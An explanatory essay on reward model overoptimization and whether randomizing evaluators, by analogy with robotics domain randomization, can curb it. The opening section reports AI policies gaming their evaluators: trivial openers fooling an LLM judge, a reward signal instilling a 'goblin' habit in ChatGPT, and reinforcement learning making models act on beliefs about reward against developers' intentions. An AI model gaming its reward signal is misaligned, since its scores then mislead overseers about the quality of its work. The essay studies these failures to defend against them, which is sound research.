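# Randomizing the evaluator as a defence against reward model exploitation

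## How policies exploit evaluators, and what randomizing an evaluator means

In much of a language model's later training, the model writes responses to prompts, an automatic process scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and whatever produces the score is called the evaluator. The evaluator can be a neural network fitted to human judgements, a second language model acting as a judge, or a suite of tests that a program has to pass. Developers care about true quality, meaning how good a response actually is, but evaluators measure it with some error. When a policy raises its score through those errors rather than by producing better responses, researchers call this reward hacking, or exploitation of the evaluator.

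Robotics engineers had a similar problem with inaccurate simulators and reduced it by varying the simulator at random. Whether the same method protects an evaluator depends on which outputs the evaluator misjudges and how training leads a policy to produce them.

### From preference pairs to a score

The best-studied learned evaluator is the reward model, a language model with an extra output that returns a single number. Its training data are comparisons. Annotators see a prompt x and two responses, a and b, and pick the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links those picks to scores r:

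P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a response that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log P over the dataset. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

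The policy then trains against r by reinforcement learning. It samples responses, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of the better-scoring ones. Developers commonly subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

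The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that π₀ would rarely write. Training maximizes the average score minus λ times this divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes sense because a reward model learns from a limited range of responses, often written by π₀ or a similar model, and its scores are most reliable within that range.

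The exact solution to this objective is π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses it in a toy example with three possible responses. The starting model writes them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature. If only the third response has the feature, at full strength, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response scores highest.

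With λ = 0.1, the policy still improves: average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.82, because most of the probability that shifts moves from the middling response to the good one. With λ = 0.02, the third response takes 86% of the probability and average acceptability drops to 0.47. The reward model's average score rises in both cases, from 0.45 at the start to 0.53 with λ = 0.1 and 0.63 with λ = 0.02. The reward model looked reasonably accurate at the start because it correctly ranked the two responses that made up 98% of the output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that optimization can concentrate where a reward model's error is large and positive, even if the model is accurate on average over its comparisons.

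Best-of-n sampling applies the same pressure without any training. A fixed model writes n responses, and the system keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimization. The KL divergence from the original model is usually calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm, which gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000. An error in the evaluator's scores matters here only if it changes the ranking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that overrating every response by the same amount does no harm.

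### The overoptimization curve

The classic measurement, in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used models of the GPT-3 generation. Tracking true quality with human labels while a policy trained would have been too expensive, so they used a gold reward model instead, a network of 6 billion parameters whose scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, optimized policies against these smaller models, and scored the policies' output with both the smaller models and the gold model.

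The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the small model's score went on rising. The stretch after the peak is overoptimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gain and β governs how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point.

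Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score declined later and more gently, while α in reinforcement learning hardly changed with size. More comparisons also helped, though less predictably, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues suspected that other training settings could change this.

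In a derivation important for randomization, Gao and colleagues suppose that a score equals true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) extra points of quality. Noise of this kind makes selection less effective, but it can't bend the curve downwards, because a higher score always means higher expected quality. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where a feature such as length no longer tracks quality. That error is systematic, because the evaluator overrates the same sort of response every time.

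### What later work found

The curve has held up well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and supplied the missing law for data. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed. So the sensible KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √(log M) by about 40%. More preference data is a slow way out of the problem. (Their experiments selected and reweighted responses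 from a fixed model; they didn't train policies.)

Language-model judges show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy using a weaker judge that checked medical answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the policy on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

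Picking the evaluator with the best test accuracy doesn't solve this either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared short-story judges that reason before giving a verdict with ones that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but the gold judge rated the policies trained with the other judges higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, so reasoning may not be the cause. Still, accuracy on a fixed set is weak evidence of how well a judge will rate the responses a policy drifts towards.

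*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed into empty openers such as "Thought process:", which a 72-billion-parameter judge kept marking as correct answers. To predict which loophole a policy will exploit first, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, took 14 families of such junk answers and multiplied how often the starting policy wrote each one by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They call the product exposure. In all 12 of their main runs that ended in exploitation, the first loophole to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted the first loophole in only 6. A loophole took over after a few hundred rewarded responses, and those with higher exposure took over sooner. However, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the junk answers in the policy's fine-tuning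 data, because their small policy almost never wrote them unprompted.

Gao and colleagues excluded policies that deliberately manipulate their evaluator, because models in 2022 were too weak to do this. That exclusion is harder to defend now. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, found that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to act on its beliefs about what earns reward, even when this goes against its developers' intentions. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks.

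### Goblins in ChatGPT

A small but well-documented case comes from a deployed product, ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was supposed to encourage playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward signal tended to favour the outputs with those words.

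The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, and a later model, GPT-5.5, picked it up before OpenAI had found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. The error was exploitable because it was consistent. If the reward had favoured goblins in one dataset and penalized them in the next, the model would have learned no preference either way.

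### The robotics parallel

A simulator plays the same role in training a robot controller as an evaluator does in training a language model. Each is an imperfect substitute for something slow and expensive to consult. An optimizer searches for whatever scores well on the substitute, including behaviour that works only because of the substitute's errors. The controller then does worse on the real robot, a loss that roboticists call the reality gap. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, separate flawed reward signals from flawed training environments but concede that the line is fuzzy, and one of their cases involves both. Agents in the video game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemies, so they let the enemies' shields regenerate and damaged them again. After that exploit was removed, the agents broke the simulator. Roboticists address the reality gap by varying the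 simulator's untrustworthy features from trial to trial, so that behaviour that depends on them no longer scores well. This approach goes back to Nick Jakobi's experiments in the 1990s.

### Four things that "randomizing" can mean

For evaluators the word covers at least four operations, and they have different effects.

- Adding noise to the score. The policy receives r(y) + ε, with a fresh ε of mean zero each time. Over many samples the noise averages out and r(y) remains, so an overrated response stays overrated. The derivation by Gao and colleagues applies: selection gets less efficient and the systematic error survives.
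- Perturbing the evaluator's input or weights. Someone rewords the response, alters the judge's instructions or shifts the network's weights slightly before scoring. The effect now depends on the response. A score that hangs on one fragile feature swings widely, and a score with broad support holds steady. Yang and colleagues do a version of this when they drop a random share of the grading criteria at each training step.
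- Drawing one member at random. The developer keeps an ensemble, meaning several evaluators (its members), and scores each response with one of them picked by lot. A loophole that only one member in five accepts pays a fifth as often. If the timing that Lyu and colleagues measured carries over, it should take about five times as long to catch on.
- Combining all members. Every member scores every response, and the policy receives the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the members' disagreement. Nothing here is random once the members exist. The mean gives each response the same expected score as a random draw does, so any advantage of drawing has to come from how the learner reacts to the extra variance.

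Each member's score is the sum of true quality, an error s that all members share, and an error of its own. Averaging over many members shrinks the individual errors towards zero, but neither averaging nor drawing a member at random changes s. Someone who builds a simulator can often list the features that have no counterpart in reality and vary those, but nobody at OpenAI had listed goblins as a feature to vary. Can a developer vary an evaluator so that its errors, including those nobody has noticed, change from one scoring to the next while good work still scores well?

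## Noise in robot simulators and the theory of minimal simulations

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise a simulator needs for its controllers to behave the same way on a real robot in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across, with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and can also measure light. They built the simulator from measurements of the real robot and used small neural networks as controllers. They trained the networks with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly scores a population of controllers and breeds new ones from the better scorers, with random changes. The score is called fitness.

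In the first task, the robot had to drive fast and straight around a small arena without hitting four cylinders. In the second, it had to reach a desk lamp. For each task, the team ran the algorithm five times at each of three noise levels: none, the level they had observed on the real robot, and double that. They then ran the resulting controllers on the real Khepera and marked, out of 10, how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation. The table gives the mean of the five marks, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

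| Task | Zero noise | Observed noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | 6.2 (4–8) | 8.0 (7–9) | 6.8 (5–8) |
| Light seeking | 5.6 (4–8) | 7.8 (6–10) | 5.4 (2–7) |

Realistic noise did best on both tasks, but the evidence is weak. The ranges overlap, each cell has only five runs, and the experimenters scored the results themselves because they saw no obvious objective measure.

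They also rated each behaviour in simulation, where the observed noise level again gave the best results. Without noise, the algorithm tended to produce strategies that scored very well or very badly depending on where the robot started. With double noise, the same controller could get very different scores in two otherwise identical tests.

### Controllers that depended on the noise level

Two of the failures are more informative than the averages. In simulation, one obstacle avoider from the zero-noise runs scored well by turning exactly 90 degrees each time, which kept it circling the arena indefinitely. This worked because the simulated robot always responded identically to the same situation. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it never settled into the circuit. Its network also ignored the sensors on one side, and it ended up hitting things.

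The other failure, a light seeker from the double-noise runs, scored 7 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for correspondence, the lowest mark in the study. It used one light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors received so little light that their readings fell in the lowest band, which gave the network no positive input. In the simulator, the doubled noise pushed both readings out of that band often enough to drive the robot forwards. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

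So noise prevented one trick but made another possible. Husbands and Harvey had earlier suggested that giving a simulator more noise than the real robot has might blur the simulator's errors in an "envelope of noise". Jakobi and colleagues thought their own results gave this idea inconclusive support.

The structure of the noise matters as well as its amount. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, placed two light sensors an inch apart on separate batteries and found that their readings had a correlation of 98% in a darkened room and 76% with the overhead lights on. Simulators usually gave each sensor independent noise. Meeden split a 5% noise level into a 3% part common to all the sensors and a 2% independent part, and compared this with 5% independent noise over ten runs each.

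After evolving in simulation and then further on the real robot, the controllers with partly shared noise reached an average fitness of 0.795, against 0.763 for the others. The difference immediately after transfer wasn't statistically significant, and at 10% noise the two models performed about equally. Meeden also interprets earlier work as showing that too much noise is safer than too little. The 1995 averages are consistent with this for obstacle avoidance but not for light seeking.

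### What a controller can safely rely on

Two years later, *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) used a different criterion of success. It counts a transfer as successful if the real robot performs its task reliably, even if it moves quite differently from the simulated one. The simulator can therefore be very crude, provided that successful controllers don't depend on the crude parts.

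Any simulator omits some features of the world and models the rest inaccurately. Jakobi's base set consists of the real interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the designer models and is willing to let the robot's behaviour depend on, such as how an infrared sensor responds to a wall. An implementation aspect is a feature of the simulator that has no basis in reality but that a controller could come to depend on.

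Implementation aspects arise because a program has to return some value in every situation. Suppose a designer knows only that a sensor pointed in a certain direction gives a reading between 0 and 13. The program might always return 7, or it might spread its readings evenly over the range. The range belongs to the base set, but the choice of 7 is an implementation aspect, and a controller that relies on it will probably fail on the real robot.

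Jakobi gives two conditions that together are sufficient for a controller to transfer:

- It is base set exclusive, meaning that its behaviour depends on the modelled base set and on nothing else in the simulator.
- It is base set robust, meaning that it still works despite the differences between the modelled base set and the real one.

A three-step method is supposed to produce controllers that meet both:

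1. Identify a base set sufficient for the task, and build a simulator that includes a model of it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so much that a controller depending on any of them can't score reliably.
3. Vary every base set aspect from trial to trial as well, enough to cover the model's likely inaccuracy but not so much that no controller can learn the task.

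The second step is meant to make a feature useless, whereas the third has to leave it useful, so a designer needs to decide which features belong to which step before choosing how much to vary them. The designer can also choose whichever base set takes the least computation, model it roughly, and vary it enough to cover the inaccuracy. Jakobi calls the result a minimal simulation.

### Why the variation has to change between trials

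Let θ stand for the simulator's settings, such as the width of a corridor or the amplitude of the sensor noise, and let ε stand for the moment-to-moment noise within a trial. If f is the score of controller c in one trial, adding noise to a fixed simulator means maximizing

average over ε of f(c, θ₀, ε)

where the settings θ₀ never change. Jakobi's method instead maximizes

average over θ and ε of f(c, θ, ε)

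with a new θ at the start of each trial. Domain randomization, the version that spread through robotics after 2016, has the same form.

Under the first objective, a controller always trains in the same simulator, however large the noise, so it can adapt to the noise's usual amplitude, as the jittering light seeker did. Under the second, behaviour that suits one θ also has to work under the others. Real sensors are noisy, so sensor noise still belongs within each trial, but Jakobi recommends changing its level between trials along with everything else.

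This works only if the versions of an implementation aspect have nothing in common. A false feature present in every version is as dependable during training as a true one. An ensemble of evaluators has the same problem when its members share an error. Jakobi admits that designers may find it very hard to rule out such features, but argues that, with enough variation, evolution will find a way to ignore an aspect much more easily than a way to use it. That seems plausible, but it's a prediction about what the search will find, and it could fail for a more capable optimizer.

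### The T-maze

The first test used the Khepera again. The robot drove down a corridor, passed through a beam of light shining from one side, and then had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The controller therefore had to store which side the light came from until the robot reached the junction.

The simulator modelled the T-maze as two infinitely long, straight corridors, using roughly 300 lines of code and two small look-up tables. When the robot had travelled a set distance along the first corridor, the program moved it to the middle of the second and turned it through 90 degrees. Since the infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, this was a good model almost everywhere. The exception was the area behind the robot at the junction, where a real maze has an opening but the simulator had a continuous wall. For that area, the program returned maximum sensor values in some trials, low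 values in others and random ones in the rest.

Jakobi listed five other implementation aspects and drew each one afresh for every trial:

- the side the light came from
- the width of the corridors, from 13 to 23 cm
- the robot's starting direction, up to 22.5 degrees either side of straight ahead
- the length of the lit stretch, from 2 to 12 cm
- the length of the first corridor, from 40 to 60 cm

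The base set varied too. A random offset to the wheel speeds made the robot curve when it would otherwise have gone straight. The infrared sensors began to respond at a distance between 7.1 and 10.1 on the simulator's scale, and reached their maximum response at a distance between 4.1 and 6.1.

A controller's fitness was its average score over ten trials of 15 simulated seconds each. The score for a trial was the distance travelled plus 100 points for a correct turn. Whenever the algorithm bred a new controller, it also tested both parents again, which reduced the effect of a lucky set of trials. A run took about four hours on a workstation and simulated more than 17 months of continuous driving.

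Jakobi then tested one evolved network on the real robot, with 20 trials in each of three corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot turned the right way in all 60 trials. The 11 cm corridor was narrower than any in the simulator, so the controller worked slightly outside the range of widths it had trained on.

### Triangles and squares under flickering lights

In the second task, Sussex's gantry robot, a camera assembly on motorized rails that moved like a small wheeled robot, had to drive to a white triangle on the wall of a black arena. The same wall also carried a white square. In 1994 researchers at Sussex had evolved controllers for this task directly on the machine, which took about 36 hours. Those controllers succeeded about 80% of the time in constrained lighting, but opening the laboratory's blinds during the day could make them fail. They failed completely when the laboratory installed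 lamps that switched on and off at different frequencies.

Jakobi's base set for this task had only two members. One was how the robot moves in response to motor signals. The other was that, under the flickering lamps, a camera pixel nearly always read between 0 and 13 when aimed at the black wall and 14 or 15 when aimed at a white shape.

How readings fell within those ranges was an implementation aspect. At the start of each trial, the program chose one of three rules: readings changed at random over time, changed only when the robot turned, or stayed constant apart from a little sensor noise. Because of the constant rule, a controller couldn't come to depend on flicker. Pixels aimed at the floor or ceiling could read anything from 0 to 15, so they carried no usable information.

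The ranges for the base set reflected known faults in the robot. Its mirror was warped and slightly misaligned, so the program shifted the camera's view by 1 to 8 degrees vertically and up to 3 degrees horizontally. It also moved the corners of each shape by up to 5 cm. The motors were unreliable, so the program varied the robot's momentum by a factor of four and changed the wheel speeds by up to 0.5 cm per second in either direction.

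Fitness was the average score over eight trials, one for each combination of four starting positions and two arrangements of the shapes. After nearly 6,000 generations, Jakobi ran one network 200 times on the real robot under the flickering lamps, and it reached the triangle 195 times. One failure happened while Jakobi was polishing the rails and blocking the light. In three others, all from the same starting position, the robot ran out of time because it had to spin round again to find the triangle.

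The improvement from 80% to 97.5%, in much harsher lighting, is impressive, but variation wasn't the only change. Jakobi first tried the 1994 type of network in the varied simulator, but repeated runs produced nothing reliable, and the successful controllers used a different network design. Neither the T-maze nor the triangle experiment included controllers trained in the same simulator without the variation, and each real-world result came from a single network. The experiments show that a very crude simulator with a lot of variation can produce a working controller, but not how much of that variation was necessary.

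The scoring probably helped too. Jakobi's argument concerns controllers that do well on every trial, but the algorithm selected controllers by their average score. These criteria favoured similar controllers because the scores had a ceiling, so a controller that failed in some trials couldn't compensate with an enormous score in others. In the T-maze, for example, a controller that always turned left earned the 100-point bonus only half the time. If a score had no ceiling, a trick that failed in most versions of the simulator could still have the best average.

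### What the designer has to know

The method relies on the designer to identify a sufficient base set. If the set is too small, the variation removes something the task needs, and no controller succeeds. The designer also has to find the implementation aspects in order to make them unreliable. Jakobi considers finding them the hardest part of this step, because most are accidental by-products of the modelling.

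There is also a limit to how much variation is useful, and it depends on the learner. The later design worked with an amount that was too much for the 1994 networks. In principle, a designer can always add variation to make up for a worse simulator, but past some point evolution stops producing controllers that score reliably.

Jakobi and Meeden both point out that controllers also lose the chance to use real features that the designer left out of the simulation. A controller that evolves on a physical robot can exploit anything in its surroundings that happens to help. Jakobi also sees an advantage in this restriction, because a controller evolved in a minimal simulation can't depend on peculiarities of one laboratory.

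Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, object that nobody has a general rule for choosing what to vary or how. Each new application therefore takes a lot of experimenting and tuning, the work that automatic optimization was supposed to save. They give legged robots as an example, because it isn't clear how to add noise to a simulated walk.

### A walking robot without random variation

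One of the successes of minimal simulation was a legged robot, though its simulator used no random variation. *Running Across the Reality Gap* (Jakobi, 1998) described controllers for a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. An accurate simulator would have had to model legs clashing, legs pulling against each other and the belly dragging along the ground. The minimal simulator left these out. It had to match reality only when the robot was walking properly, because a successful controller would never get into the other situations.

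The program calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the movements of its legs, giving less weight to a leg the higher it was. This is physically unrealistic, because a leg in the air still adds to the calculated speed. But under this rule the robot moves fastest by lifting the legs swinging the wrong way and pressing down those pushing the right way, which is how a real robot walks. The fitness score also penalized instability and dragging the belly.

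The simulated dynamics of good walking were so close to the real ones that Jakobi saw no need to vary them. The sensor model was so simple that it had no spurious features for a controller to depend on. The evolved controllers made the real robot walk, turn away from obstacles and back off after a collision. The evidence is weaker than for the other two tasks, because Jakobi reports no success counts.

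This simulator was wrong about most possible movements, but its errors didn't make bad walking score well. Jakobi warns that the approach may not help with many other robots, because a designer may not know in advance what successful behaviour looks like, or may find that behaviour no easier to model than any other.

### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Mouret and colleagues leave the simulator unchanged and use a few real trials to learn which behaviours it simulates inaccurately. They tested a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers, and scored each gait by the distance the robot covered in 10 seconds. Over ten runs, the gaits that did best in simulation averaged 1,294 mm there but 411 mm on the real robot.

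With so few parameters, the team could map the whole range of gaits, using 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four peaks, while the real one seemed to have a single important peak. Yet many gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the real robot. The simulator was accurate for these gaits, but optimization tended to find others that did worse on the real robot than in simulation.

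The team's solution is a transferability function, which takes a description of a behaviour and predicts how closely the simulation will match reality. For the walking robot, the description was the simulated distance, the average height of the body and the final heading. The evolutionary algorithm looks for gaits with both a high simulated score and high predicted transferability. Every 20 generations, it picks the gait most unlike the others, runs it on the real robot and updates the prediction. At the end, the team takes the best-scoring gait whose predicted transferability is above a chosen threshold. The process used about ten real trials.

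Mouret and colleagues argue that learning a simulator's limits is easier than correcting it. Predicting how a real robot will move requires something close to a full physical model, whereas a simple rule can often identify a bad simulation. For example, some simulated robots jump unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a height limit is enough to exclude them.

They compared their approach with four others: evolving gaits directly on the robot, using the simulator alone, following the simulator with a local search on the robot, and learning a model of the real score. The transferability approach produced the gaits that travelled farthest in reality, although they fell short of the best possible distance of about 1,500 mm. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, report that simulated and real scores differed by under 10% for high-performing gaits found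 this way, and by over 100% for the best gaits from simulation alone. None of the four alternatives used an envelope of noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether transferability works better than Jakobi's method.

Jakobi's method requires the designer to know what to vary, but it needs no real trials until the controller is finished. The transferability approach requires less of this knowledge but needs real trials during training. With an evaluator, that would mean collecting new human judgements of the policy's current responses.

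Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis suggest combining the two ideas by having simulators report a confidence along with each score. They doubt that any simulator will be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to close the reality gap easily. One way to estimate the confidence is to run the same behaviour many times with different settings, such as different amounts of friction, and measure the mean and variance of the score. A high variance would identify a gait that depends on a particular level of friction, and the algorithm could then avoid it. This method detects dependence only on the settings that someone chose to vary. A real trial can also expose errors from effects that the simulator leaves out, such as aerodynamics.

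## Domain randomization in modern robotics

Domain randomization spread through robotics because deep reinforcement learning needs millions of samples, too many to collect on a physical robot. Training consists of episodes, each of them one attempt at the task. The objective has the same form as Jakobi's. Let p stand for the distribution from which the program draws the settings θ, and J(π, θ) for the average total reward, or return, that policy π earns under them. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, then write

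J(π) = average over θ drawn from p of J(π, θ)

and training looks for the policy that makes this average as high as possible.

Like Jakobi's program, modern programs usually draw θ once per episode. According to the 2021 review, this has no rigorous theoretical justification, but there are practical reasons for it. Drawing new settings at every step would make returns far more variable and can produce nonsense. If the cubes in a stack suddenly changed size, they would overlap or lose contact.

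In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) point out that domain randomization can vary any part of the simulated task except the reward function and the discounting of later rewards. Roboticists can usually trust the reward function, because only the simulated physics or images are wrong. Randomizing an evaluator varies the reward function, which robotics holds fixed.

The usual hope is that, after enough variation, reality will look to the policy like "just another variation". As in Jakobi's method, the range of variation has to include the real value only for properties that the task depends on, such as friction, and can miss it entirely for irrelevant ones, such as the colour of a table. The review reports that unrealistic colour patterns have made vision systems more robust, but that as of 2021 no research suggested that physically implausible dynamics, such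 as negative masses, were useful.

### Random textures

The phrase "just another variation" comes from Tobin, Fong and colleagues' *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. All the training images for the task came from a simple renderer. For each one, the program chose new lights, a new camera position within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, up to ten distracting objects, and a new pattern for every surface. The patterns were plain colours, gradients and checkerboards, with no attempt at realism.

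On 480 real images, the network's estimates were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation, so it did not handle real images quite as well as another simulated variation. The estimates were still accurate enough for a robot arm to pick up the target in 38 of 40 attempts on increasingly cluttered tables.

The team also removed parts of the variation one at a time. Without distracting objects in training, the error on cluttered real images rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, although it hardly changed when the object was alone on the table. Fixing the camera's position made the network slightly worse. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures and lights. Leaving out random noise in the images changed the average error by at most 0.1 cm.

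These results are about perception. The network learned from images labelled with the right answer, so it never searched for actions that a faulty simulator would reward.

### Random dynamics

A policy that chooses actions does carry out such a search. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target, with a reward that depended only on whether the puck was close enough. The simulator had 95 random parameters. The mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter to four times its default, and the damping of each joint from a fifth to 20 times. The team did little calibration, and the same commands produced visibly different movements in the simulator and on the real arm.

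They compared four kinds of policy. The simulation figures below are success rates over 100 episodes with random settings, including for the policy trained without randomization.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, trained without randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| No memory, trained with randomization | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Last eight states and actions as extra input, with randomization | 87% | 70% | 20 |
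| Recurrent network with learned memory, with randomization | 91% | 89% | 28 |

In the first two rows, randomization is the only change, and the same type of network goes from no successes to about two in three. Jakobi's experiments lacked a comparison like this. The trials are few, but a difference that large is unlikely to be luck. The team didn't test a recurrent network without randomization, so the table doesn't show how much memory would achieve alone.

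Peng and colleagues then trained the recurrent policy with one source of variation removed at a time. Its success on the real arm fell to 64% with the arm's masses fixed, 48% with the puck's friction fixed, 29% with the interval between actions fixed, and 25% without observation noise. The two largest losses came from removing irregular timing and sensor noise, which every real robot has and an idealized simulator leaves out. Image noise, by contrast, had barely mattered to Tobin's detector. The benefit of noise seems to depend on whether the real task contains something like it.

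The team also attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which reduced friction and made the contact with the table less regular. The policy succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as without the packet. It had probably never trained on anything quite like this, so the method can work even if the simulator doesn't reproduce reality exactly.

### OpenAI's robot hand

The best-known demonstrations used a humanoid hand with 24 degrees of freedom. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained it to turn a block to a requested orientation, then to another, until it dropped the block. They first calibrated the simulator against the real hand and then drew values around what they had measured. Their ranges were mostly narrower than those for the pushing arm:

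- the dimensions of the block, within 5% of the measured values
- masses, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the measured values
- friction, from 0.7 to 1.3 times
- the damping of the joints, from 0.3 to 3 times

They also imitated faults that the simulator didn't model, including slack in the motors, delayed actions and moments when the tracking system lost sight of a marker. They applied small random forces to the block to stand in for any other unmodelled effects. Part of the sensor noise stayed the same throughout an episode and part changed at every step.

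Some features were too hard to randomize convincingly. The fingertips contained pressure sensors whose readings also depended on temperature, atmospheric pressure and the shape of the contact. The distribution of those readings was hard to specify, so the team withheld them from the policy. This sacrificed useful information but prevented the policy from depending on a badly simulated sensor.

Training used 384 machines, which together generated about two years of simulated experience per hour. Andrychowicz and colleagues credit their success on the real hand to a policy with memory, the scale of training, and the use of randomization along with calibration.

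A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used the same type of hand on an object that was much harder to manipulate. An ordinary solving program worked out the moves, and neural networks sensed the cube's state and carried the moves out. The main new component was automatic domain randomization, which widens the distribution of simulator settings during training so that the tasks keep getting harder. This meant the designers didn't have to fix the final ranges in advance.

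The simulation still had to be accurate, even with greater variety. The real hand's fingers bent differently from the simulated ones, so the team added a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger except the thumb and recalibrated the joints. This improved performance significantly. They also modelled the cube as 26 separate pieces, because a real cube is slightly elastic and a face can turn even when its neighbours aren't perfectly aligned.

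Researchers still use domain randomization for robot hands. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) compares policies trained with and without random variation in properties such as motor effort and object size. Training with this variation consistently improved performance on unseen hands, especially those least like the training hands. This result is about transfer between hand designs, so it's only indirect evidence about the reality gap.

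### Why memory helps

Suppose a puck needs a gentle push on a slippery table and a hard push on a rough one. A policy that receives only the current positions of the arm and the puck cannot distinguish the two tables, so it has to use a compromise push on both. A policy with memory can push once, observe how far the puck slides, and adjust the next push.

The recurrent network of Peng and colleagues adapts without explicitly estimating friction. At each step it receives the current state and its own previous action, and updates an internal summary of the episode so far. Andrychowicz and colleagues give a similar reason for using memory, which is that the first few movements can reveal how heavy the object is or how fast a finger moves. Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs of this adaptation on the Rubik's cube task. They describe it as learning at test time, even though it happens in the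 network's internal state.

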